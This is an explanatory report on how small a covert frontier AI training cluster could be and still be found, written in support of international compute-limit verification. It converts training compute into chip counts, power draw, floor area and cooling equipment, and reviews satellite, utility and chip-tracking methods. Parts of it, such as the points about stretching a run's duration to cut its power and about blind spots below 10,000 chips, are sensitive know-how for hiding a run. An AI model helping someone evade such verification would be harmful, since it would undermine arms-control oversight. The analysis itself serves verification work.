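# Minimum detectable cluster size for a frontier AI training run

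## What does it mean for an AI cluster to be detectable?

The minimum detectable cluster size is the size of the smallest group of AI chips that an outsider could find from physical traces such as a building, a cooling plant, waste heat, or a large electricity bill. Interest in this threshold comes from arms control. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. The effectiveness of such a cap depends on how well compliance can be checked. A government that suspects a rival of cheating would want to know how physically large a forbidden training run would be and whether anyone would notice it.

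### From arithmetic to megawatts

Training adjusts the internal numbers of an AI model, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model does its task well. A run's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

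The chips that do this work are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Their speeds vary widely, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing speed. The draft treaty defines one H100 as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Training runs reach only part of the peak, often 30 to 45 percent, a share engineers call utilization.

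IT power is the electricity that a site's servers, storage and networking draw. Facility power also includes cooling, electrical losses and lighting. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), so a site with 10 megawatts (MW) of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 draws 13 MW. Outside observers care mostly about facility power, because the utility meters the whole site and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat that the cooling plant must remove. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates roughly 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

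People use "training run", "cluster" and "data center" loosely, but the differences matter for detection. A training run is a computation with a start and an end. A cluster is a set of accelerators with links fast enough to work on one job together. A data center building can hold one cluster, several, or part of one, and a campus is a group of buildings on one site. A run might occupy a tenth of a campus for a month, or it might spread over several campuses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. The draft treaty tries to cover such runs by treating chips as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the connections between separate servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their network lets them share a workload.

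So there is a mismatch at the start. Cameras and electricity meters pick out buildings and campuses, while the proposed agreements mostly limit runs.

### The limits that someone would have to check

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit AI capabilities, which are the underlying concern, but nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. Limiting compute is more practical because the number of operations in a training run can be counted in advance.

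Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements or ways of verifying them, four of which contain numerical limits. One is the draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition against superhuman AI. Another, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that could halt large training runs. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). The limits Koopmanschap and Barten collected are below, with computing speeds converted to H100s at 989 trillion operations per second each.

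| Proposal | Training compute: ban above | Training compute: license or monitoring above | Limit on computing speed | Check against the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | Above 16 H100-equivalents, monitored sites only | All figures match |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | Paper gives 10^25 only as a common trigger for scrutiny |
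| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents); license above 10^17 (about 100) | Figures as Koopmanschap and Barten report them |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100-equivalents); license above 10^18 (about 1,000) | Both bans match, as an example; the speed limit there covers running AI. License figures as Koopmanschap and Barten report them |

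The table in *How to Catch a GPU* wrongly classes 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit, meaning a ban, in the Pause Button paper (Al Ramiah and colleagues). That paper mentions the figure only as a threshold for closer scrutiny that regulatory proposals "often cite". It focuses on how to enforce a limit and suggests that expert panels revise the number as technology changes. That leaves three proposals that set their own bans, one at 10^24 FLOP and two at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

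Owners could keep clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross the line by accident. The threshold follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running in a faster 8-bit format at 50 percent utilization would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Someone could therefore do a small run on chips that no inspector watches, but a forbidden run would take impractically long. Similarly, under the limits in *A Narrow Path*, a cluster exactly at the banned speed would have to run at full speed for 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the banned total.

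A limit on speed makes the subject tractable because it turns a rule about a calculation, which has no visible size, into a rule about hardware, which takes up space and draws power. What verifiers must look for varies widely with the rule. Enforcing a ban on clusters of 10,000 chips means looking for a large industrial power load, while enforcing the 16-chip rule means looking for a few cabinets in a room. No method of remote detection comes close to covering both.

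### Noticing a site, recognizing it, and knowing what it does

"Detecting an AI data center" can mean three different achievements, and claims about detection often slide between them.

The least demanding form of detection is noticing that a site exists. An analyst might see a new roof in a satellite image, or a utility engineer might see a steady 10 MW load where there was none last year.

Recognizing the site as a data center means ruling out similar-looking facilities. Data centers draw a high load that varies little between day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, and at smaller sizes, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out because they are also buildings full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275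 MW, with individual sites reaching 500 MW.

Establishing that the site trains AI is harder still. A known data center may be hosting websites or running finished models to answer users' questions (inference), and the same accelerators can do both inference and training. The size of the power load does not show which of these the site is doing. Monitoring network traffic from outside does not show it either, because the updates that chips constantly exchange during training stay on the internal network, and the traffic entering and leaving the site is modest and intermittent. Even sensors inside the building may not be enough. Scher and Thiergart judge that classifying chip activity by signs such as power consumption is likely difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the inspectors, though temporary access to the code would help.

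An inspector enforcing a limit in FLOP needs to know how much computation a training run has used, as well as whether one is happening. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for compute use that can't be carried out by satellite. A data center registers what its chips have been doing, inspectors test the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

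*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats accounting for the use of known data centers and ruling out hidden ones as separate goals. Remote detection matters mainly for hidden data centers, where it only has to raise enough suspicion to justify a visit. Under the draft treaty, an accuser would need to show only that the accelerators exist, because an undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would be a violation whatever the chips were computing.

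### The detection floor

The detection floor is the smallest facility that a given method finds with a stated reliability and a tolerable number of false alarms. Scher and colleagues judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, that those with 10,000 are likely also relatively easy, that the difficulty at 1,000 is unclear, and that detection may become quite difficult below 100. This ranking is sensible, but it doesn't establish a detection floor because it includes neither a hit rate nor the number of innocent sites that the search would flag by mistake.

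False alarms matter more when searching a country than when checking one address. A method that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites is quite good for checking a single building that an informant has named. Used to pick out AI sites among all the world's data centers, it could raise many false alarms, depending on how small a site the search includes. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which estimated that 335 to 1,325 sites worldwide draw more than 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. The method would wrongly flag about 3 to 13 of the larger sites, which inspectors could work through in a season, but 100 to 300 sites if the search went down to 0.1 MW.

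But that assumes someone already has a list of data centers. A searcher without one must screen ordinary buildings, and a 0.1 MW load looks like that of a mid-size commercial customer, of which the United States alone has millions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, each million screened yields 10,000 false alarms. If five hidden clusters were among them, even a method that flagged all five would leave the searcher to pick them out from those 10,000. The problem is the low base rate, which is the share of searched sites that are hidden clusters. The same instrument can therefore usefully detect much smaller clusters at a known address than across a country.

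Some methods are useful only for confirming a suspected site. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, even when the equipment is underground, but someone has to place the sensors nearby first. Satellite photography is suited to the initial search of a large territory.

How reliable detection must be depends on its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten set a strict standard, counting detection as successful only if no facility above the limit remains unknown. A government that only wants to deter cheating could perhaps accept much lower reliability if the penalty for being caught were heavy enough. Combining methods helps in either case. Two methods that each miss 30 percent of sites would together miss 9 percent if their failures were independent. The failures may well be correlated when an owner is deliberately hiding a site, since the same effort can defeat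 both methods.

### Acting alone or with the host state's help

A government can photograph any other country from orbit without permission. Aircraft give a sharper view but need access to the country's airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires the utility's cooperation. Arms-control treaties call a state's monitoring with its own instruments "national technical means", and several forbid parties to interfere with it. The draft treaty's definition includes satellites, aircraft, thermal imaging and signal interception.

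Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. To find smaller ones, they expect to need the host state's authorities, which can require owners to report clusters, check chip sellers' records, interview the technicians who build data centers and send in the police. But the government that holds these powers may itself be cheating, and the treaty's drafters concede that a country could undermine its own count. They propose further intelligence work and challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site it suspects.

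Baker and colleagues see a similar trade-off. National intelligence gathering may be feasible without anyone's consent, but its results are hard for third parties to verify, and they treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart go further and prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is narrow and because distributed training lets many sites work as one cluster.

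But tracking new chips doesn't locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking worked perfectly, a search for existing chips would be needed only once, at the start of an agreement. The research group Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably identify the smaller firms that own many of the remaining 4.5 million, but Koopmanschap and Barten still estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

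## How much power does a training run of a given size need?

Chips with no known owner still draw electricity somewhere. Two short calculations estimate how much power a training run needs. The first converts the run's training compute into a number of chips, and the second converts that number into megawatts. Some of the inputs are poorly known, and others depend on the cluster operator's choices. Together, they can change the estimate for a single run by a factor of almost thirty.

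### From operations to chips

The number of chips is the total work divided by the work that one chip can do in the time available:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,250 H100s to finish in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. At that utilization, each chip performs about 396 trillion 16-bit operations per second, out of a peak of 989 trillion. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

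Peak speeds come from the chipmakers' datasheets. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit formats. Both figures assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications when a model's numbers include zeros in a regular pattern. According to a footnote in the H100 datasheet, the speeds are half as high without it. As far as Epoch AI knows, frontier developers mostly train without sparsity, so the halved "dense" figures are the right ones here. Nvidia already lists dense training speeds for its newest chips, so halving those would overestimate the size of the cluster.

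Utilization is below 100 percent because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for someone to replace a broken part. The range of 30 to 45 percent is a working assumption. Very large clusters probably fall lower in that range than small ones because more chips have to exchange results and more of them fail. The figure has to cover the whole 90 days, including the hours when the run has stopped, so it will be lower than one a developer reports only for the hours when everything worked.

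The 90 days are a convention that makes runs comparable. Nothing in the physics stops an operator from taking longer.

### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation behind the group's database of AI data centers, supplies the other half of the conversion:

facility power = chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × peak PUE

A server needs more power per chip than the chip's own rating, because the server also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and often fans. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, but rates the DGX H100, its standard server with eight H100s, at up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip.

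The factor of 1.14 accounts for IT equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage and network switches. Epoch AI derived it from expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for a newer system, the GB200 NVL72. Applying it to every type of chip, as Epoch AI does, is a simplification, but the factor is small enough that an error in it would not matter much.

Peak PUE compares the site's capacities, whereas the PUE that companies advertise is an average over time. The average is usually a little lower because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google reported an average of 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, and the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average of 1.44 at sites of 30 MW or more. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information about a site.

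The servers for the 10^25 run's 3,250 chips need 4.1 MW. Other IT equipment raises the total to 4.7 MW, and cooling and electrical losses raise it to between 5.7 and 6.6 MW. Because every step is a multiplication, the figures for the other reference runs differ from these only by powers of ten.

| Reference run (90 days, 40% utilization, 16-bit) | H100s | Server power | IT power | Facility power at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 |
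|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.41 MW | 0.47 MW | 0.57–0.66 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 4.1 MW | 4.7 MW | 5.7–6.6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 41 MW | 47 MW | 57–66 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 410 MW | 470 MW | 570–660 MW |

For H100s, 0.6, 6, 60 and 600 MW are good round numbers to remember. They cover only the part of a site that the run occupies.

Nvidia published a power budget for a 100 MW AI site in August 2026 in which 20 MW goes to facility overhead. That implies a PUE of 1.25, which is within Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI also collected six estimates of facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, some from reported capacity and others from its chip and cooling models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The estimates for this well-documented site vary by about a third, which is a reasonable guide to how precise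 any figure in the table can be.

When Epoch AI knows a site's IT power but not what chips are inside, it uses the same model in reverse to estimate the number of chips. It guesses the type of chip from the owner's purchases, then divides the IT power by the power per chip, including overheads. For servers from makers other than Nvidia, it multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover both the server and the other IT equipment, a figure it also took from the GB200 NVL72. Epoch considers calculations from a known number of chips more trustworthy than estimates from cooling equipment, but chip counts are harder to find.

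### What newer chips change

Combining the two formulas eliminates the number of chips and leaves the energy a server uses per operation. An H100 server running at its peak uses about 1.3 trillionths of a joule per 16-bit operation. A faster chip reduces the power a run needs only if its speed has grown more than its power draw, and recent Nvidia generations have raised both.

Nvidia sells its newer systems as whole cabinets. The GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled cabinet. Each GPU has a dense peak of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations. According to Nvidia's hardware guide, the cabinet draws about 120 kW, or 1.67 kW per GPU. Nvidia lists the same 16-bit and 8-bit peaks for the cabinet's successor, the GB300 NVL72, but the newer cabinet needs more power. Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled equipment and 18 kW of air-cooled equipment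 for its version.

The newest generation is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia lists each Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. These speeds are 1.6 times those of a GB200 chip in 16-bit and 3.5 times in 8-bit. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis gives the same 8-bit ratio. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists the same speeds but marks them as preliminary.

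Rubin's power ratings are harder to determine. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's plan for complete data centers, provides 227 kW of cooling per cabinet, or 3.15 kW per GPU. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a maximum of 240 kW per cabinet. For Rubin chips in eight-GPU servers, Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives about 225 kW for 64 GPUs, or 3.5 kW each. Supermicro's figure seems best for a cabinet under heavy load. It also fits Epoch AI's factors well, since Supermicro allots 5 MW to a block of 16 cabinets and 16 × 227 kW × 1.14 × 1.2 comes to 4.97 MW.

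| System | Server power per chip | Dense peak, 16-bit (trillion per second) | Dense peak, 8-bit (trillion per second) | Facility power per chip at a PUE of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (DGX H100) | 1.28 kW | 989 | 1,979 | 1.9 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 1.67 kW | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.5 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1.89 kW | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2.8 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 3.15 kW | 4,000 | 17,500 | 4.7 kW |

The PUE of 1.3 is the midpoint of Epoch AI's range and matches its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which gives facility power as typically about 1.3 times IT power. The GB200 row may be slightly low. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for that system specifies 1.2 MW for a block of eight cabinets, or 2.08 kW per GPU before facility overhead, compared with 1.90 kW here (1.67 kW times 1.14).

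Applied to the reference runs, still at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, these figures give the following facility power.

| System and number format | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 3,250 | 0.61 MW | 6.1 MW | 61 MW | 610 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,630 | 0.31 MW | 3.1 MW | 31 MW | 310 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 1,290 | 0.32 MW | 3.2 MW | 32 MW | 320 MW |
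| GB200, 8-bit | 640 | 0.16 MW | 1.6 MW | 16 MW | 160 MW |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 800 | 0.38 MW | 3.8 MW | 38 MW | 380 MW |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 180 | 0.09 MW | 0.9 MW | 9 MW | 86 MW |

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the size that Scher and colleagues would ban, needs 64 GB200 chips in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less than one cabinet. On Rubin it needs about 18 chips, or a quarter of a cabinet.

Rubin appears to need slightly more power than GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic, though that could be an artifact of comparing a cautious cooling allowance with a typical draw. Under any reasonable choice of rating, a developer who insisted on 16-bit training would save little or no power by upgrading, because most of Rubin's extra speed is in the lower-precision formats.

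For training, the rated figures imply that GB200 needs a little over half the power of H100s in the same number format. The true saving may be larger, because this estimate assumes equal utilization, which is generous to the older chips. Nvidia projects that a cluster of about 32,000 GB200 chips would train a model of 1.8 trillion parameters four times as fast as the same number of H100s, although GB200's peak speed is 2.5 times as high. If that projection held, GB200 would need about a third of the power of H100s. Nvidia also advertises GB200 as delivering 25 times the performance of air-cooled H100s at the same power, but that comparison is for running a finished model to answer users.

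### Which inputs move the answer most

The table below changes one input at a time for a 10^26 run on H100s, starting from 61 MW.

| Input | Starting value | Alternatives | Facility power | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 90 days | 180 or 30 days | 31 or 184 MW | 6 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 31 MW | 2 |
| Utilization | 40% | 45% or 30% | 55 or 82 MW | 1.5 |
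| Actual draw as a share of rated draw | 100% | 72% | 44 MW | 1.4 |
| Peak PUE | 1.3 | 1.2 or 1.4 | 57 or 66 MW | 1.2 |

The run needs about 9 MW if all five inputs are at their lowest-power values and about 265 MW if they are all at their highest. Both extremes are unlikely, but power depends enough on these inputs that a limit in FLOP has no single equivalent in megawatts.

The power needed depends most on the run's duration, which is entirely the operator's choice. The run in the table uses about 130 gigawatt-hours of electricity however long it lasts, so an operator could complete it in 30 days at 184 MW or in a year at 15 MW. A company racing its competitors would be unlikely to wait a year, because its model would be out of date by the time it was finished, but a government working in secret might accept the delay. Several of the proposals include speed limits to guard against such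 slow runs.

The effect of the number format depends on the chip. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed of an H100 or a GB200, but it multiplies Rubin's by 4.4. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs already use 8-bit numbers, so the 16-bit rows describe a somewhat outdated practice. The 8-bit rows probably understate the power needed, because they assume that a chip still reaches 40 percent of a peak that is two to four times as high, although its memory and network connections are no faster. Developers also tend to keep the more sensitive calculations in higher precision. If utilization fell to 25 percent, the 10^26 run on GB200 would need 25 MW instead of 16. Rubin also has a 4-bit training format with twice the speed of its 8-bit one, but it is even more doubtful that a run using it would reach 40 percent of peak.

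The format also affects what "H100-equivalent" means. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while Scher and colleagues define an H100 by its 16-bit speed. Each GB200 chip counts as 2.5 H100s either way, but a Rubin GPU counts as 4.0 in 16-bit and 8.8 in 8-bit. Anyone writing a rule based on H100-equivalents will have to specify the format, because an owner would cross the draft treaty's limit of 16 with four Rubin chips under the treaty's 16-bit definition, but with two under Epoch AI's.

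#### Rated and actual draw

Power ratings describe a worst case. Operators traditionally reserve enough power for every cabinet to reach its maximum at once, which rarely happens. In Nvidia's August 2026 tests, software called MaxLPS shifted unused power between cabinets, which let operators cut the power reserved for a GB200 cabinet from 125 to 90 kW, or 72 percent of the original, without losing throughput. For Vera Rubin, the reserve fell from 136 to 101 kW. Both tests involved inference. Nvidia expects cabinets to draw more on average when a site does mainly training but gives no number, so 72 percent is best read as a lower bound for training.

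For Rubin, the gap between rated power and power use in practice is large. Nvidia now advertises 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site that uses this software, or 2.5 kW of facility power per GPU. That is just over half the 4.7 kW in the table of chips, and it would reduce the power needed for the 10^27 run in 8-bit arithmetic from 86 MW to 46 MW. The higher figure is safer for a training run, at least until someone publishes measurements of Rubin cabinets during training.

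The power figure an outsider should use depends on the method of detection. Builders size the substation and cooling plant for the rated load, so an analyst working from photographs is estimating capacity. Electricity meter readings and waste heat reflect the actual draw. The load also fluctuates during training as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Nvidia found that energy storage in newer power supplies reduced peak grid demand by 30 percent during the training of a language model. Average draw over hours or days is therefore a better guide to a cluster's size than brief peaks.

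### Why some papers equate 10,000 H100s with 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need 10 MW, citing the DGX H100 datasheet, but Epoch AI's factors give nearly twice that. The GPUs fill 1,250 servers, which draw 10.2 kW each, or 12.75 MW in total. Other IT equipment raises the total to 14.5 MW, and a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 raises it to 17–20 MW.

The lower number seems to be rounded to the nearest power of ten. It lies between the rated power of the chips alone, 7 MW, and that of the servers, which leaves no power for cooling. Running below the rated maximum could explain part of the difference, but at 72 percent of rated draw, 10,000 H100s would still need about 14 MW.

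A factor of two hardly matters in a paper that compares facilities of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips. It matters more when converting a detection floor into chips. If a method can detect facilities down to 10 MW, the smallest detectable cluster has about 5,300 H100s, and a cluster of 10,000 would be well above the floor.

The 10 MW figure is correct if the 10,000 H100-equivalents are GB200 hardware, which means about 4,000 chips that need 9.8 MW at a PUE of 1.3. On Rubin, the same computing speed needs about 5 MW if counted in 8-bit arithmetic and 12 MW if counted in 16-bit. One therefore can't estimate power closely from a number of H100-equivalents without knowing the type of chip.

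All later conversions use facility power of 1.9 kW per physical H100, 2.5 kW per GB200 chip and 4.7 kW per Rubin chip. A cluster of 10,000 physical H100s therefore needs 19 MW.

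## How much floor area and cooling plant does that power take up?

Data centers hold their servers in racks, steel cabinets about 60 cm wide, 120 cm deep and a little over 2 m tall. The power each rack draws, called rack density, determines how many racks a run needs and how large a hall they fill. Rack density has risen more than tenfold in a few years, which makes floor area a poor guide to computing power. For the same power, the equipment that gets rid of the heat has shrunk much less than the floor area has.

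### From 10 kW to 600 kW per rack

Racks of conventional servers draw roughly 5 to 15 kW. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics described the industry as jumping from racks below 10 kW to racks of 120 kW, with H100 racks in between. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* recommends four DGX H100 servers per rack, which hold 32 chips and draw just over 40 kW by Nvidia's figures. But Nvidia has told customers that two servers per rack is the practical maximum in an ordinary air-cooled hall, and that three or four are practical only where the operator designed the hall for them. A rack with four of the later DGX B300 servers draws about 56 kW.

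The cabinet-sized systems draw much more power, at about 120 kW for GB200, 136 kW for GB300 and up to 227 kW for Vera Rubin. Nvidia kept the same basic rack design for all three.

Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, is supposed to draw 600 kW with 144 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced it in 2025 for the second half of 2027. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* cites a SemiAnalysis claim that a circuit board at the center of the rack is hard to manufacture. Nvidia denies the delay, according to Tu (2026), *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*. The 600 kW figure dates from the first announcement and could also change. Even so, ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, already discusses racks above 400 kW.

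Designers pack GPUs tightly into racks mainly so that the chips can exchange data over copper cables, rather than to save floor space. Copper cables need almost no power but work only over "a meter and a bit", as Nvidia's Ian Buck told Data Center Dynamics. Nvidia once designed a more spread-out machine with optical links but abandoned it because the optics consumed half the power. Designers will keep packing chips together as long as copper is the better choice.

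### Why air cooling gives out

If the air passing through a fan-cooled server warms by 15 °C, each cubic meter carries away about 17 kilojoules, so a 40 kW rack needs about 2.3 cubic meters of air per second. A 120 kW rack would need 7, and a 227 kW rack 13. The front of a rack is only about 1.3 square meters, so air would have to enter the 227 kW rack at 10 meters per second. Fan power also rises with roughly the cube of the airflow.

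Water carries more than 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. In direct-to-chip cooling, coolant flows through a metal cold plate on each processor. Pipes take the warmed coolant to a distribution unit, where a heat exchanger typically passes the heat to a second loop that runs outdoors. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), Nvidia's account of its Rubin cooling system, describes a coolant of 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol. The coolant can enter the rack at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. With that 10-degree rise, a 227 kW rack needs a little under 6 liters of coolant per second, which fits through an ordinary pipe.

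GB200 and GB300 racks still have some fans, although liquid removes 90 percent or more of the heat. Rubin racks have no fans. Removing the fans and air passages also saves space. Business Today's *NVIDIA says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy* reports that systems that took up six rack slots now fit in two.

### From racks to square meters

A rack covers about 0.7 square meters of floor, but people need to reach it from both sides. Allowing 3 square meters per rack accounts for its share of the aisles. The storage and network switches add 14 percent to the servers' power and need their own racks. If each of those racks draws 15 kW, which is a reasonable density, a Vera Rubin rack needs about two of them. Nvidia's reference "pod" of 1,152 Rubin GPUs has 16 GPU racks and 24 other racks, or 1.5 per GPU rack, and some of the 24 are for inference.

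The table gives the hall area for 1 MW of facility power, at a PUE of 1.3.

| Type of rack | Power per rack | GPUs per rack | Hall area per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 10 kW | None | 230 m² |
| H100, two servers | 20 kW | 16 | 120 m² |
| H100, four servers | 41 kW | 32 | 70 m² |
| GB200 NVL72 | 120 kW | 72 | 36 m² |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 72 | 28 m² |
| Kyber (as announced) | 600 kW | 144 | 26 m² |

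Most of the saving in floor area has already happened. Kyber would save hardly any more, partly because its power and cooling equipment fills a second cabinet of the same size and because network and storage racks already take up most of the hall.

The rest of the building contains switchgear, batteries, pumps, corridors and a loading area. The space these need grows with the power rather than with the number of racks. If they take 60 square meters per MW, the whole building takes about 100 square meters per MW for GB200 chips and 130 for H100s. The 60 square meters is a guess at a compact layout and needs checking against a real building.

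OpenAI's site in Abilene is a good test of the compact allowance. Epoch AI estimates that each building there draws 147 MW. The developer, Crusoe, announced in 2025 that the eight buildings would total about 4 million square feet, or 46,500 square meters each. The compact allowance predicts 14,000 square meters per building, less than a third of the announced size. The announced size works out to about 320 square meters per MW, and the racks with their aisles would fill only about a ninth of the floor.

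The building is probably so much larger because the developer had no need to save space. Land in west Texas is cheap, and the shell of a building costs little compared with the chips inside it. Wide spacing also leaves room for air handlers and for different equipment later. Abilene's ratio is therefore a better guide to what companies build openly, while the compact figure is a better guide to what a run physically needs. The table below uses them as the two ends of a range.

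| Reference run | GPU racks, H100 (16-bit) | Hall | Building | GPU racks, GB200 (8-bit) | Hall | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 | 40 m² | 80–190 m² | 1 | 6 m² | 15–50 m² |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 | 420 m² | 780–1,900 m² | 9 | 57 m² | 150–500 m² |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 | 4,200 m² | 7,800–19,000 m² | 90 | 570 m² | 1,500–5,000 m² |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10,000 | 42,000 m² | 78,000–190,000 m² | 890 | 5,700 m² | 15,000–50,000 m² |

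Rubin chips in 8-bit arithmetic would need about half as much building as GB200s.

*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reproduces a common classification of data centers by floor area. On H100s, the 10^24 run fits in the smallest class, "micro", which goes up to 5,000 square feet (465 square meters). The 10^25 run needs a "small" data center. Only the 10^27 run comes near the "hyperscale" class, which starts at a million square feet (93,000 square meters), but on GB200s it would fall well short.

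### Where the heat goes

Almost every watt that enters a data center leaves as heat. Nvidia's *Cooling and Airflow Optimization* advises designers to size the cooling for the full heat load of each rack, even where a single power circuit carries only half of that load. Three kinds of outdoor equipment remove most of the heat.

A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. It works only while the outdoor air is cooler than the coolant, so it suits chips that tolerate warm coolant. Parker reports that Nvidia expects its Rubin design, with coolant at 45 °C, to need chillers for perhaps 1 percent of the year in some climates. Removing 1 MW of heat with air that warms by 12 °C takes about 72 cubic meters of air per second. At a typical air speed through the radiator, this requires about 30 square meters of dry cooler.

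Air-cooled chillers use a refrigeration cycle, like a household air conditioner, and can make water colder than the outdoor air. The Abilene buildings have rows of these chillers, each with 24 fans. If each fan moves about 6 cubic meters of air per second, a chiller releases about 2 MW of heat. About 0.5 MW of that comes from its own compressors, leaving roughly 1.5 MW of useful cooling.

Cooling towers are far more compact because evaporating one kilogram of water removes as much heat as warming about 200 kilograms of air by 12 °C. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, or 30 MW per tower. The water flow in the building's permit implies almost exactly the same total. Per megawatt, those towers have about a sixth of the fan area of the chillers at Abilene. Smaller towers exist too, such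 as the 1 MW units Supermicro sells with its Rubin systems.

Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can make a power estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers. When Epoch AI identifies the type correctly, its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

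The table lists the equipment the reference runs need on H100s, excluding spare units. The heat load is slightly above the IT power because power supplies and lighting also give off heat.

| Reference run on H100s | Heat to remove | 24-fan air-cooled chillers | Or cooling towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.5 MW | 1 | 1 small (1 MW) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 MW | 4 | 5 or 6 small |
| 10^26 FLOP | 50 MW | 33 | 2 large (30 MW) |
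| 10^27 FLOP | 500 MW | 330 | 17 to 20 large |

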